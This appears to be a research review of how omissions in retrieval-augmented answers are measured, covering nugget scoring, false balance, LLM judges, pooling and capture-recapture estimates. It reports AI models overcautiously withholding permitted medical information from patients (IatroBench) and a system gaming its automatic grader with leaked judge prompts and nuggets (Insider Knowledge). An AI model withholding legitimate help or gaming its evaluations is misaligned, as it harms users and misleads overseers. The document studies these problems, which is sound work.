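Samuel and colleagues assembled 334 questions from seven existing datasets and tested six combinations of retriever and reranker. On a set of multilingual news questions, adding a reranker called Rank1 to a dense retriever barely changed relevance, from 0.819 to 0.821, but lowered subtopic recall from 0.836 to 0.786, a loss that a developer who looked only at relevance would have missed. On a set of conversational questions, relevance ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across the six combinations while subtopic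 recall stayed between 0.58 and 0.64, so large gains in relevance brought in few new facts.

In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the wording of a question that produced the most relevant ranking often did not produce the answer with the best nugget score. They tested 30 generated rewordings of each of 56 TREC questions.

The seven datasets in CoverageBench don't all measure the same thing. In one, the "nuggets" are attributes such as a region of the world or an article's popularity, and in another they are turns in a conversation. Results for one dataset are therefore more meaningful than the average over all seven. A language model supplied many of the labels that link passages to nuggets. On the TREC 2024 questions, human assessors agreed with it on 69% of the passages it counted as relevant, so some nuggets probably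 count as found when they are not. Subtopic recall, like plain recall, gives every nugget equal weight.

### Two answers about drug X

Suppose the experts label five of the ten facts about drug X "vital": the main favourable finding, the two placebo trials, the regulator's kidney warning and the guideline recommendation. They label the other five facts, all favourable findings, "okay".

Answer A states all six favourable findings and both placebo trials. It mentions that some patients had heart rhythm problems but not that they had kidney disease, so the warning gets partial support. It omits the guideline. Answer B states three favourable findings, including the main one, and gives the warning and the guideline in full. It omits both placebo trials.

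The experts also assign severity weights of 9 to the warning, 3 each to the guideline and the two placebo trials, and 1 to each favourable finding. The weights total 24.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| All, strict | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Vital | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Vital, strict | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted (okay nuggets count half) | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Weighted, strict | 0.73 | 0.53 |
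| Severity weights, partial credit | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Severity weights, strict | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Answer A wins or ties on every score except the last, which uses severity weights and strict grading. On that score, A earns 6 points for the favourable findings and 6 for the trials, or 12/24, while Answer B earns 3 + 9 + 3, or 15/24. Partial credit would give A half of the warning's 9 points and put it ahead again with 16.5/24.

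The ranking depends on the weight of the warning, w. Answer B has 6 + w points. Answer A has 12 under strict grading and 12 + w/2 with partial credit. B leads under strict grading if w is above 6, and with partial credit if w is above 12. Reporting these thresholds lets readers see how much the result depends on a debatable number.

Partial credit is more worrying here because it rewards a warning that leaves out who is at risk, and such a warning is of little use. Strict grading is therefore safer for facts whose omission could cause serious harm. For the facts that are most dangerous to omit, an evaluator could fail any answer that leaves one out, instead of averaging scores.

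### Who decides what is vital?

For the 20 questions with handwritten lists, human assessors labelled 59% of their nuggets vital, while GPT-4o labelled 70% of its own nuggets vital. Pradeep and colleagues did not measure how much human assessors differ from one another, so it is unclear how much of this gap is a difference between people and machines.

The choice of nugget list can change scores substantially. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports official results for 25 questions. NIST scored the same answers with the same automatic grader against two nugget lists, one handwritten and one automatic. The median strict vital score was 0.488 with the handwritten list and 0.155 with the automatic one. One of the team's systems, built on the open model GLM-5, scored 0.550 with the handwritten list and 0.288 with the automatic one. The team's best system on the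 handwritten list scored 0.691 and 0.644, so the gap between the two systems more than doubled.

The assessors labelled no nugget vital for two of those questions. Every system scored 0 on both, so even perfect answers could not have averaged more than 23/25, or 0.92. A vital-only average should exclude such questions.

These labels always require judgment, but an evaluator can tie that judgment to a stated reader and decision. A cardiologist and a historian of medicine may answer "Is this fact important?" differently. "Could a patient deciding whether to take this drug be harmed by not knowing this fact?" is a narrower question, and experts can give reasons for their answers. Patients may also reasonably add facts that clinicians would not, such as whether a drug is safe to take before driving.

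### Outlying studies and false balance

Experts who search for contrary evidence will find some on almost any question. If they label every contrary study vital, the score will reward answers that present a settled matter as open, which journalists call false balance. In 1998, for example, a paper on 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, and large studies have found no link. An evidence set that required the 1998 finding would penalise answers that rightly gave it no weight. The retraction could be an okay nugget, or a vital one if the user asks about that paper.

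The test for decisive evidence helps decide which contrary studies belong in the set. Suppose six trials with 1,000 patients each find that a drug prevents two days of migraine a month, and a seventh finds no effect. If the seventh trial had 100 patients, the average weighted by trial size falls from 2 days to 1.97, and an answer can safely omit it. If it had 6,000 patients, the average falls to 1 day, and an answer that omits it would mislead.

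That calculation doesn't work for rare harms. A small study can be the first to report a dangerous side effect, and larger trials may have excluded the patients at risk. An unconfirmed report of serious harm may therefore belong in the set even if it doesn't change any average, provided that it is marked as unconfirmed in the nugget.

The wording of a nugget can also prevent false balance. An answer that says only that studies disagree gets full credit for the nugget "Some trials found no effect", but for "Two small trials out of eight found no effect" it must also give the proportion. AutoNuggetizer's prompts don't address this. The system draws nuggets from any passage related to the question, and its instructions don't tell it to consider how strong the evidence is.

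Experts who exclude outliers could protect a wrong consensus. The best safeguard is to write the inclusion rules before looking at the results, and to base them on a study's design, size and reliability. A rule that excludes small trials must then exclude small favourable ones too.

### Old sets and shared blind spots

An evidence set describes what experts knew on a certain date. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly one goes out of date. They checked 640 nuggets, drawn up for 203 questions from programmers about the software toolkit LangChain, against technical documents from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own collection of files shrank by two thirds in that year, but the later documents supported all but one of the nuggets, often because the information had moved to other projects' pages.

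The ranking of 14 retrievers also stayed similar between the two years. Kendall's τ was 0.978 for the share of relevant documents found, but only 0.692 for the share of nuggets covered, which was the measure closest to omission and the least stable.

This result is less reassuring for medicine. Kuissi and colleagues reused the old nuggets, so they tested whether old facts were still findable, but not whether those facts were still correct or whether a good answer in 2025 needed new ones. If the regulator extended drug X's warning to everyone over 65, an answer with the old warning would still get full marks against an old evidence set, and an answer with the new warning would get no credit for it. An evidence set needs a date, and someone has to review it whenever a relevant guideline or safety notice changes.

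A set can also be incomplete from the start, because nobody can read a whole collection for every question. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of medical benchmarks, has 63,650 passages and 3,185 queries, or about 203 million query-passage pairs. Its developers used the standard shortcut, called pooling, in which they judged only the top 20 passages from each of six retrievers and counted everything else as not relevant. TREC's assessors likewise wrote nuggets from pooled documents.

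Pooling can penalise a new system for finding documents that earlier systems missed. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this on four datasets by marking as not relevant any documents that only one family of retrievers had found. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, 10 of them on a set of questions about COVID-19 and none on a set of general questions. Judging each new system's additional documents corrected all 19 errors.

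The same remedy works for nuggets if experts add facts they had missed when a new system finds them, then regrade older answers against the longer list. This doesn't help with evidence that every system misses, such as a contrary trial that all the retrievers rank low. Independent searches by experts reduce that risk, but estimating what the set still lacks is a separate problem.

### Long answers that list everything

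Nugget scores measure recall, so a system can raise its score by writing more. Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers in 2024 generally contained more vital nuggets, though the number also varied widely among answers of the same length. In 2026, with answers limited to 1,024 words, Zendel and colleagues found that length and coverage had an average correlation of 0.42 on one set of questions with human-written criteria and 0.72 on another set with automatic nuggets. The longer answers came from different systems than the shorter ones, so length may not have caused all of the difference in coverage.

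A word limit is the simplest defence against padding. An evaluator can also divide the number of nuggets covered by the number of sentences, or combine coverage with a precision measure, as RAGTIME does by taking the F1 of nugget coverage and sentence support. But F1 doesn't penalise a long list of true, well-cited but unnecessary facts, so it can't replace the word limit.

Human readers sometimes prefer the answer that covers less. On 17 questions in the 2026 evaluation, assessors compared answers from the GLM-5 system and a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They favoured GLM-5 on 13, although it covered 82% of the listed items and the GPT-5.6 Sol system covered 89%. GLM-5's reports were shorter and easier to read, but neither property predicted on which questions it won by a larger margin, so Zendel and colleagues leave the reason for the preference open.

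This is a fair objection to using coverage to measure overall quality. It is weaker as evidence that the missing items didn't matter, because a reader who compares two answers without a list is unlikely to notice what either or both leave out. On another 25 questions, assessors wrote nuggets before comparing the answers, and the GPT-5.6 Sol system came out ahead. That difference could be due to chance or to the different questions, but it is what we would expect if writing a list first makes omissions easier to see.

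Very short answers are also a danger. On a question about the rules for using AI in hiring, the GLM-5 system wrote a 922-word draft, and a reviewing step then prompted it to add a citation to the first sentence. The system returned only that sentence, which was 21 words long. The software accepted it as the whole report, which received a nugget score of 0.

### What systems gain from knowing the test

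A system can also score well because its developers know what the evaluator will look for. Dietz, Li and colleagues measured this in a January 2026 experiment, reported in *Insider Knowledge*. They used 19 report requests from a TREC 2024 test. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each request without help from a language model. A language model then graded the reports against those nuggets.

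The team's own system, Crucible, first guesses what the nuggets might be. It then searches for passages that address its guesses and builds a report from the best sentences. The researchers gave it two kinds of inside information:

- **The judge's prompts.** Crucible used them to discard sentences that the judge would reject. The share of citations that the judge accepted rose by 18% to 20%. Nugget recall generally fell, since this step can only remove text.
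- **The real nuggets.** Crucible used them in place of its guesses, and nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%.

With both, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real achievements. When they compared two reports on the same topic, one from the ordinary system and one from the fully informed system, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

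*Beyond Relevance* defends the use of a language model as grader partly on the ground that human assessors wrote the nuggets. The experiment shows the limit of that defence, because humans wrote all of these nuggets too, and a system that had them could still exploit them. This can happen without a leaked list. Crucible guessed some of the real nuggets, including one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay. Guessing should be easier still when a language model drafts the official list, since a competing system may use a similar model.

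A companion paper on Crucible, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), argues for building nuggets into a system. A program that lists the facts an answer needs before writing it may really omit fewer of them. Crucible clearly outperformed an earlier nugget-based system, Ginger, on the same TREC test. But Crucible's developers had that evaluation in mind and Ginger's had a different one, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain readers would notice.

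Results from TREC 2025 suggest that the automatic judge can miss real differences between methods. In the RAGTIME track, filtering citations with the judge's own prompts raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people did the grading, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks used different questions and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the human graders separated methods that had received almost identical automatic scores.

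Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that keep the nuggets and prompts hidden from developers. They also suggest varying the prompts and using a judge model developers have not had access to. A company that audits its own RAG system can do much of this by having a separate team hold the evidence set and by replacing questions once developers have seen them. If developers use missed nuggets to fix the system, the company needs new questions to tell whether the system now omits less evidence in general or only covers those nuggets.

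## Can a language model notice what is missing?

Language models are much better at checking an answer against a list than at working out what should be on the list. Without an expert's list, a developer can ask a model whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, split the question into parts and check which ones the answer covers, or ask a model for harmful omissions. The first two checks usually miss a consideration that neither the passages nor the question suggests, such as a kidney warning when a patient asks only whether a migraine drug works. A model asked for harmful omissions might identify the warning, but a large study of that approach could not measure how often models catch such omissions because it had no expert labels.

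### Finding deleted lines

Omissions are easiest to notice when the model is also given the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes on GitHub, then gave each model both versions and asked for the missing lines. If the original contains 117, 121, 125 and the copy contains 117, 125, the correct answer is 121. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved every case.

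The models did much worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the 14, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. But when the team inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, models found nearly all of the insertions. GPT-4.1-mini's F1 on poems was close to 99.5% for inserted lines and 30.2% for deleted ones. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to notice that an answer lacks a single warning.

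Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the parts of its input, has nothing to weigh where a line has been removed. When they put a marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where the gaps were and how many to look for. An evaluator can't use such markers because, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out, anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

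These models are now out of date, and good scores for current ones are hard to find. In June 2026, the project's own leaderboard, on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page, still had 2025 models at the top. A third-party listing, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has a May 2026 entry for the even older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pipeline that uses code. It scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on code changes. Code may therefore solve much of this task, but a program that compares two texts still needs the original.

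The closest test of recent models, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), uses images. It gave nine models 452 pictures with an essential part edited out. GPT-6.1 Sol reported that the part was not visible in 46.9% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70.1%. All nine models got the same 73 pictures wrong. These results may not carry over to text, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models notice what is missing.

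### Guessing what should be there

With the original at hand, a model only has to compare two texts. A RAG answer comes with no original, so the model has to produce its own list of needed facts, and it can fail in two ways:

chance of finding an omission = chance of listing the fact × chance of noticing that the answer lacks it

If a checking model lists half of the facts an answer needs and correctly checks 90% of those, it will find 45% of the omissions. More careful checking can't raise that above 50%. The checking model may also have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model that wrote the answer, in which case it is least likely to list the facts that are missing.

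*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well models can list missing items by asking them to review sets of acceptable answers, such as synonyms. When two members of a set were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. These models proposed about 1.1 additions per item even when the set was complete, so the low rate wasn't because they rarely suggested anything. GPT-5.1 detected far more of the gaps, but the paper attributes this to a greater tendency to suggest additions, not a better ability to find what was missing. Tests of an omission detector should therefore include complete answers, because a detector that always reports a gap will seem to catch many omissions.

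### Do the passages contain enough to answer?

One way to avoid the list is to judge the passages against the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. Their check works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question and the retrieved passages, but no answer.
2. It decides whether the passages contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. It may combine facts but may not assume links that the passages don't state.
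3. It labels the passages sufficient or insufficient, and the system can use the label to decide whether to answer, search again or decline.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage saying that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, since superseded, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The published scores imply that it labelled four insufficient sets of passages as sufficient and four sufficient sets as insufficient. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. A much cruder method, checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer, reached 81%.

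The models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the passages fell short, so a system that declined all such questions would lose many good answers. They instead combined the label for whether the passages were sufficient with the model's confidence in its own answer. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the system answered.

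Testing whether the retrieved passages are sufficient helps against wrong answers but does little about one-sided ones. Suppose a retriever returns only the six favourable findings about drug X, the invented migraine drug. They pass because they support a plausible answer to whether the drug works. Joren and colleagues knowingly accept passages that support an incorrect answer, because a working system has no correct answer to compare them with. Under their definition, contradictory information can also make passages insufficient. A retriever that missed both placebo trials could therefore pass while one that found them failed. A developer who tuned the retriever to pass more often would then reward omissions.

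Some later classifiers handle disagreement better. *SURE-RAG* (2026) judges the passages as a set, labeling them as supporting an answer, refuting it or being insufficient. Scoring passages separately and keeping the highest score lets one supportive passage hide a missing fact, and averaging the scores can let neutral passages outweigh a decisive refutation. The system's F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.91 on a test built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking facts. The paper warns that such artificial tests can contain shortcuts, such as differences in length, that inflate scores. A classifier also can't weigh a refutation that isn't among the passages.

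*S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a sufficiency judge to decide whether to keep searching. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 6.44% of the insufficient sets of passages and rejected 31.60% of the sufficient ones. This is a sensible way to err, since an unnecessary search takes a little time, while a wrong acceptance ends the search too early. But HotpotQA questions have short, definite answers, so a set of passages is complete once it contains the facts needed to derive the answer. For a question such as whether a patient should take a drug, there is no comparable point at which the evidence is complete. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares several detectors of evidence gaps and includes a prompt with much the same limit, because it has a model judge only whether a diligent reader could derive a definitive answer.

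### Which parts of the question does the answer cover?

A classifier that returns one label can't show which part of an answer is missing. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, propose a method called Q-CARE that checks the parts separately:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions. It leaves a question with a single focus as it is, divides a broad one into aspects and divides a multi-step one into steps.
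2. The model splits the answer into separate claims.
3. For each sub-question, it collects the relevant claims and decides whether together they answer it fully.

The completeness score is then:

completeness = sub-questions that the answer fully covers / all sub-questions

Suppose a patient asks whether drug X prevents migraine and whether it is safe with kidney disease. An answer that addresses only the first question scores 1/2. Q-CARE also checks which retrieved passages could answer each sub-question, so a developer can see whether the retriever found anything about kidney disease.

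Choi and colleagues tested the method on answers to 320 questions from eight datasets. Its completeness scores correlated with human judgments at 0.52 on questions with definite answers and 0.47 on open-ended ones. Ragas, the best of the other tools at judging completeness, reached 0.44 and 0.28. When GPT-5-mini replaced the default Qwen model, the method's correlation on open-ended questions fell from 0.47 to 0.23.

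Even these modest correlations are weak evidence of how well the method detects omissions that the question doesn't hint at. The human annotators also used sub-questions written by GPT-5, and judged whether each answer covered them. People checked how GPT-5 split the questions and almost always agreed with it, but they were checking whether the parts captured everything in the question. If the patient asks only "Does drug X prevent migraine?", the method should leave the question whole, and an answer giving just the favourable findings can score 1.0. A broader question, such as whether to take the drug, might produce a sub-question about side effects, but an answer could satisfy it by mentioning nausea without mentioning kidney disease.

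The test set had 567 sub-questions, fewer than two per question on average. A developer could add standing sub-questions, such as who should not take the drug, whether any studies found no effect and what current guidelines recommend. With these three added to the original question, the answer on drug X would score 0.25 instead of 1.0. Choi and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the checker could tell a true answer from a false one. Otherwise, an answer that falsely claimed "no studies found otherwise" would appear to cover the sub-question about studies that found no effect.

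### Asking a model for harmful omissions

A prompted detector relies on what the model already knows about the subject. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, built one for answers to mental health questions:

1. A language model receives the patient's question and the answer.
2. It looks for relevant missing information that could make the answer harmful to the patient.
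3. For each omission, it gives an explanation, a level of harm and its confidence. It doesn't quote the answer, since there is no sentence to quote.

In a more elaborate version, other models criticise the list and the detector revises it. A reviewing model ends the exchange when the critics approve or after a fixed number of rounds.

This approach has an advantage over the other two because it can raise a concern that the question never mentions. But the team had no expert labels for its 29,256 answers, so it could not report how many of the detected omissions were real or how many real ones the detector missed. The average number detected varied with both the model that evaluated the answer and the model that wrote it. The evaluators were small models from 2024. The study also found low agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.118 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance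 would produce), but this was agreement about whether answers recommended home care, a medical visit or further tests, not about omissions.

A detector of this design can't report a warning issued after its training, or a fact that exists only in a company's files. It also isn't given the retrieved passages, so it could report drug X's kidney warning as missing only if it had learned of the warning in training, even if the retriever had found it. Supplying the passages should help with facts that were retrieved but left out of the answer. For facts the retriever missed, the detector would need to run its own search, such as the separate search for contradictions described earlier.

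Checking a suggested omission is difficult too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a study of clinical notes in which a panel reviewed errors flagged by LLM judges. The panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses, 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Either most of the suspected omissions were false alarms or the panel rejected real ones because it had no text to point to, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. An automatic search for a better judge prompt selected one that told the judge to enumerate, which turns looking for absences into a series of checks for presence.

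### Do several judges do better than one?

Many evaluations ask a judge for a single completeness score instead of a list of omissions. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with human raters on RAG answers from three datasets. A different model was the best single judge of completeness on each dataset, with a Kendall's τ between 0.40 and 0.43. For groundedness, the best single judge reached 0.63 across that task's datasets.

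The team then trained a program to predict which judges would be reliable for each answer, and averaged the selected judges' scores. This raised τ for completeness to between 0.44 and 0.54. The program learns from human scores, so it still requires some human rating, though less than before. Human scores are also an imperfect standard for omissions, because each rater probably overlooks some, as the pharmacists' reviews of rewritten medicine guides suggested.

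A jury of models can also miss an omission that some of its members notice. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models rate medical answers for seven kinds of harm from 0 to 1. They took the median for each kind and called an answer critical if any median reached 0.4. If two jurors notice a missing warning and give 0.8, but the other three don't and give 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the omission isn't flagged. The median protects against one juror's inflated score, but when most jurors tend to overlook omissions, a person should review any serious omission that even one juror reports. The framework also scores incomplete clinical information together with false statements, as "informational" harm, so its results can't show how often answers left something out.

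### IatroBench and the omissions a judge scored as zero

A judge can miss omissions even when it has a reference answer. Gringras, a physician, wrote the 60 scenarios in IatroBench, which cover emergencies, medication, mental health crises and other situations. In 54 of them, the advice he considered clinically right conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. The other six are controls in which caution is correct. For each scenario, he listed six to eight critical actions that a good response should include. Six models answered every scenario ten times without retrieving any documents, producing 3,600 responses.

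Forty-four of the 60 scenarios form 22 pairs, each presenting the same case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In the tranquilliser case described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 refused the patient a tapering schedule but gave it to a psychiatrist in all five graded responses. Omission harm averaged 2.0 for responses to the patient and 0.2 for responses to the psychiatrist. No other clinician has settled whether the patient should have received a schedule, and according to the reference answer, a ten-day plan is too short for a safe full taper.

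The table gives average harm for the five models that Gringras compared on all the pairs. The omission scale runs from 0 to 4 and the commission scale from 0 to 3. The commission column covers all the scenarios, and the omission columns cover only the pairs.

| Model | Commission | Omission, asked by a patient | Omission, asked by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
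| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.53 | 2.15 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

All five models withheld more from patients than from doctors, by an average of 0.38. In the eight pairs that Gringras audited in detail, the gap was concentrated in actions likely to trigger a model's caution, such as giving a tapering schedule. Models supplied 68.9% of these actions to patients and 82.0% to doctors, counting partial mentions as half. For other actions, the rates were 71.2% for patients and 72.9% for doctors. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the user's stated profession may not explain the whole gap.

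GPT-5.2 returned blank responses to 73 of 220 doctors' prompts, but to none of the 220 patients' prompts. Omission needs its own scale because a test that measured only errors of commission would have counted every blank as safe. Nearly all the blank responses had used up the output limit, so the cause may have been technical.

The scores in the table come from a "structured evaluation", in which Claude Opus 4.6 marked each critical action as present, partial or missing before scoring the response. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as an ordinary judge, scored responses on a general rubric. Both models had the reference answer. The structured evaluation found some omission harm in 551 of the 767 responses that both models scored, and the judge gave 477 of those 551 (86.6%) a zero.

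The rubric, rather than a weak judge, seems to explain this result. It caps omission harm at 1 if the response offers at least one concrete step the user could take. A refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department therefore scores no higher than 1, even if it leaves out most of the critical actions. Two physicians who graded 100 responses with the same rubric mostly agreed with the judge. Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.571 between the judge and one physician, 0.745 between the judge and the other, and 0.578 between the two physicians.

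The cap can't fully explain the scores, because it allows a 1 and the judge usually gave 0. The rubric reserves 0 for a response that offers a viable path to resolution, and a grader could count a referral as one. The scores also depend on the judge. With the same rubric, GPT-5.2 scored omissions 0.31 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored them 0.50 points higher.

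Opus was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own responses. It scored its own gap between patients and doctors at 0.65, the largest of the five, but the Gemini judge scored Opus's gap at 0.06 and found the largest gap, 0.83, in Llama 4. The overall gap is more reliable than any single model's figure, since it was still 0.22 under the Gemini judge. Gringras chose scenarios likely to make models withhold information, so these averages don't estimate how often they do so in ordinary use.

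It is also uncertain how many of the 477 zeros were mistakes. The structured evaluation was sometimes inconsistent, labelling 329 responses as having addressed every critical action but marking at least one action as missing in 98 of them. Only seven responses were scored by both the structured evaluation and the physicians. The structured evaluation gave those an average of 1.43, and the physicians gave them 0.14 and 0.00, but the physicians were using the lenient rubric. A fairer check would have physicians go through the critical actions themselves.

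## How can you estimate what was missed when no complete list exists?

An evaluator can estimate how much a system missed without reading the whole collection. They can judge everything that several different systems return, measure how much separate searches overlap, read a random sample of what no search returned, or plant a known document and check whether the system finds it. These methods work fairly well when evidence is plentiful. They are least reliable for the rare trial or warning that every search tends to miss, and when they err, they usually overestimate how complete a search is.

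Searchers can't reliably judge how much they have missed. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such high precision for high recall.

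### Judging everything that several systems return

Pooling means judging only the documents that at least one system ranked highly and counting the rest as not relevant. As *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains, the hope is that a diverse set of good systems will together find most of the relevant documents.

Pooling the results of several systems gives each system's recall relative to the pool. Suppose three systems together find 50 relevant papers on a drug, and one of them finds 40. Its pooled recall is 80%. If the collection holds another 50 relevant papers that none of the three returned, that system's true recall is 40%, but you can't tell this from the pooled results.

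The systems should therefore differ in how they search. Yilmaz and Mitra (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pools drawn only from traditional word-matching systems. Such pools could bias the evaluation of neural retrievers, which may return relevant documents that word matching misses.

Language models have made pooling cheap enough to repeat. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* describes how a team at JPMorganChase compared 62 retrieval setups for a financial news system, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. For each new setup, the model judged only the documents that no earlier setup had returned, which let the team reuse 65% to 80% of its judgments. On public benchmarks, recall was 17% to 39% lower with the model's labels than with human ones, because the model counted more documents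 as relevant. The gap was similar for all the systems, so it had little effect on their ranking, but it makes the recall figure a doubtful estimate of how much a system missed.

Even very different retrievers can miss the same documents if they all receive the same query. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that varies the query instead. A language model lists the topics that the answer and its passages already cover, then writes five questions about aspects they don't. The same retriever searches with each question, and a judge keeps the documents that add something new. The loop runs up to three times. On a set of COVID-19 questions, 21.2% of the relevant documents it found were absent from the combined top 500 results of BM25, a dense retriever and a hybrid of the two. Annotators examined 123 such documents, mostly from that set, and decided that 78.9% added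 information the original answer lacked.

Developers can run this on a live RAG system without labels, for roughly $0.59 to $2.05 per question. But the method discards any document that its judge marks "Contradictory", which could include a trial that found no effect. A developer looking for contrary evidence would have to change that rule. A list of gaps also doesn't show how many remain. On the COVID-19 questions, the method found only 22% of the known relevant documents.

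*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a small, direct check of what a pool leaves out. All four screening workflows had excluded 209 of the records, so nobody read those in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. On a second look, 11 were clearly outside the review's scope, but the reviewers couldn't rule out the other two from their titles and abstracts.

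### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and checks what share of the next catch is marked. Two literature searches can be used the same way.

Suppose search A finds 40 relevant papers, search B finds 30, and 20 appear in both. A found 20 of B's 30 papers, or two thirds. If B's papers are a fair sample of all the relevant ones, A also found about two thirds of the total, which must then be about 60. The searches found 50 different papers between them, so both missed about 10. In general:

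estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

That estimate can be well off when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a slightly different formula for two people who each try to find everything:

missed by both ≈ (found by A − found by both + 1) × (found by B − found by both + 1) / found by both

Here the formula gives an estimate of 21 × 11 / 20, or about 11.6, missed papers. The companion formula gives a standard deviation of 6.2, so anywhere from about 5 to 18 missed papers would be unsurprising.

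Webster and Kemp apply this to a medical review in which one author picked out 177 relevant papers, another picked out 265, and 171 papers were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about four relevant papers that both authors missed, in addition to the 271 they found between them. That is excellent recall, but it applies only to the screening, because both authors worked from the same 8,000 or so search results. The estimate doesn't include relevant papers that the database search failed to return.

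The method also provides a check on Lau and Golder's comparison of the research assistant Elicit with human searchers. The human teams had included 195 publications. Elicit found 70 of those, plus 11 eligible ones that the teams had missed. The teams therefore found 70 of Elicit's 81, or 86%, which is well below the 94.5% recall that Lau and Golder reported for them. Webster and Kemp's formula gives an estimate of about 22 publications that neither Elicit nor the teams found, with a standard deviation of about 8. This estimate is rough because it combines four reviews on different subjects.

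### When searches share a blind spot

Capture-recapture works only if papers that turn up in one search are no more likely than others to turn up in the other. Suppose a collection holds N relevant papers, and each has its own chance p of appearing in search A and q of appearing in search B. The expected overlap is:

N × (average p × average q + covariance of p and q)

The covariance is positive when both searches favour the same papers. The overlap is then too large, and the estimated total too small.

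Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, and the searches find 40 and 30 of them. If the searches are independent, about 12 papers will appear in both, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. But if both tend to find the same well-known papers, 20 might appear in both, and the formula gives 60. The searches have found 50 papers between them, so their combined recall is 50%, but the formula puts it at 83%.

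RAG systems are especially prone to this error because retrievers tend to have the same biases. If two of them rank every contrary trial too low to return, their overlap measures only how completely they found the favourable ones. Webster and Kemp warn similarly about any group of papers that is much harder to find than the rest. They suggest treating the result as a lower bound on what both searches missed, which is sensible when the searches have similar biases. But if the searches look in different places, such as trial registries and journals, they may overlap very little, and the estimated total will be too high.

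The results of two searches can't show how dependent the searches are on each other. With three or more, a statistician can model the dependence, but the estimate of how many articles were missed varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a reanalysis of two systematic reviews in which one method estimated 82 missing articles for the first review and another estimated 127. For the second review, the estimates were 140 and 188.

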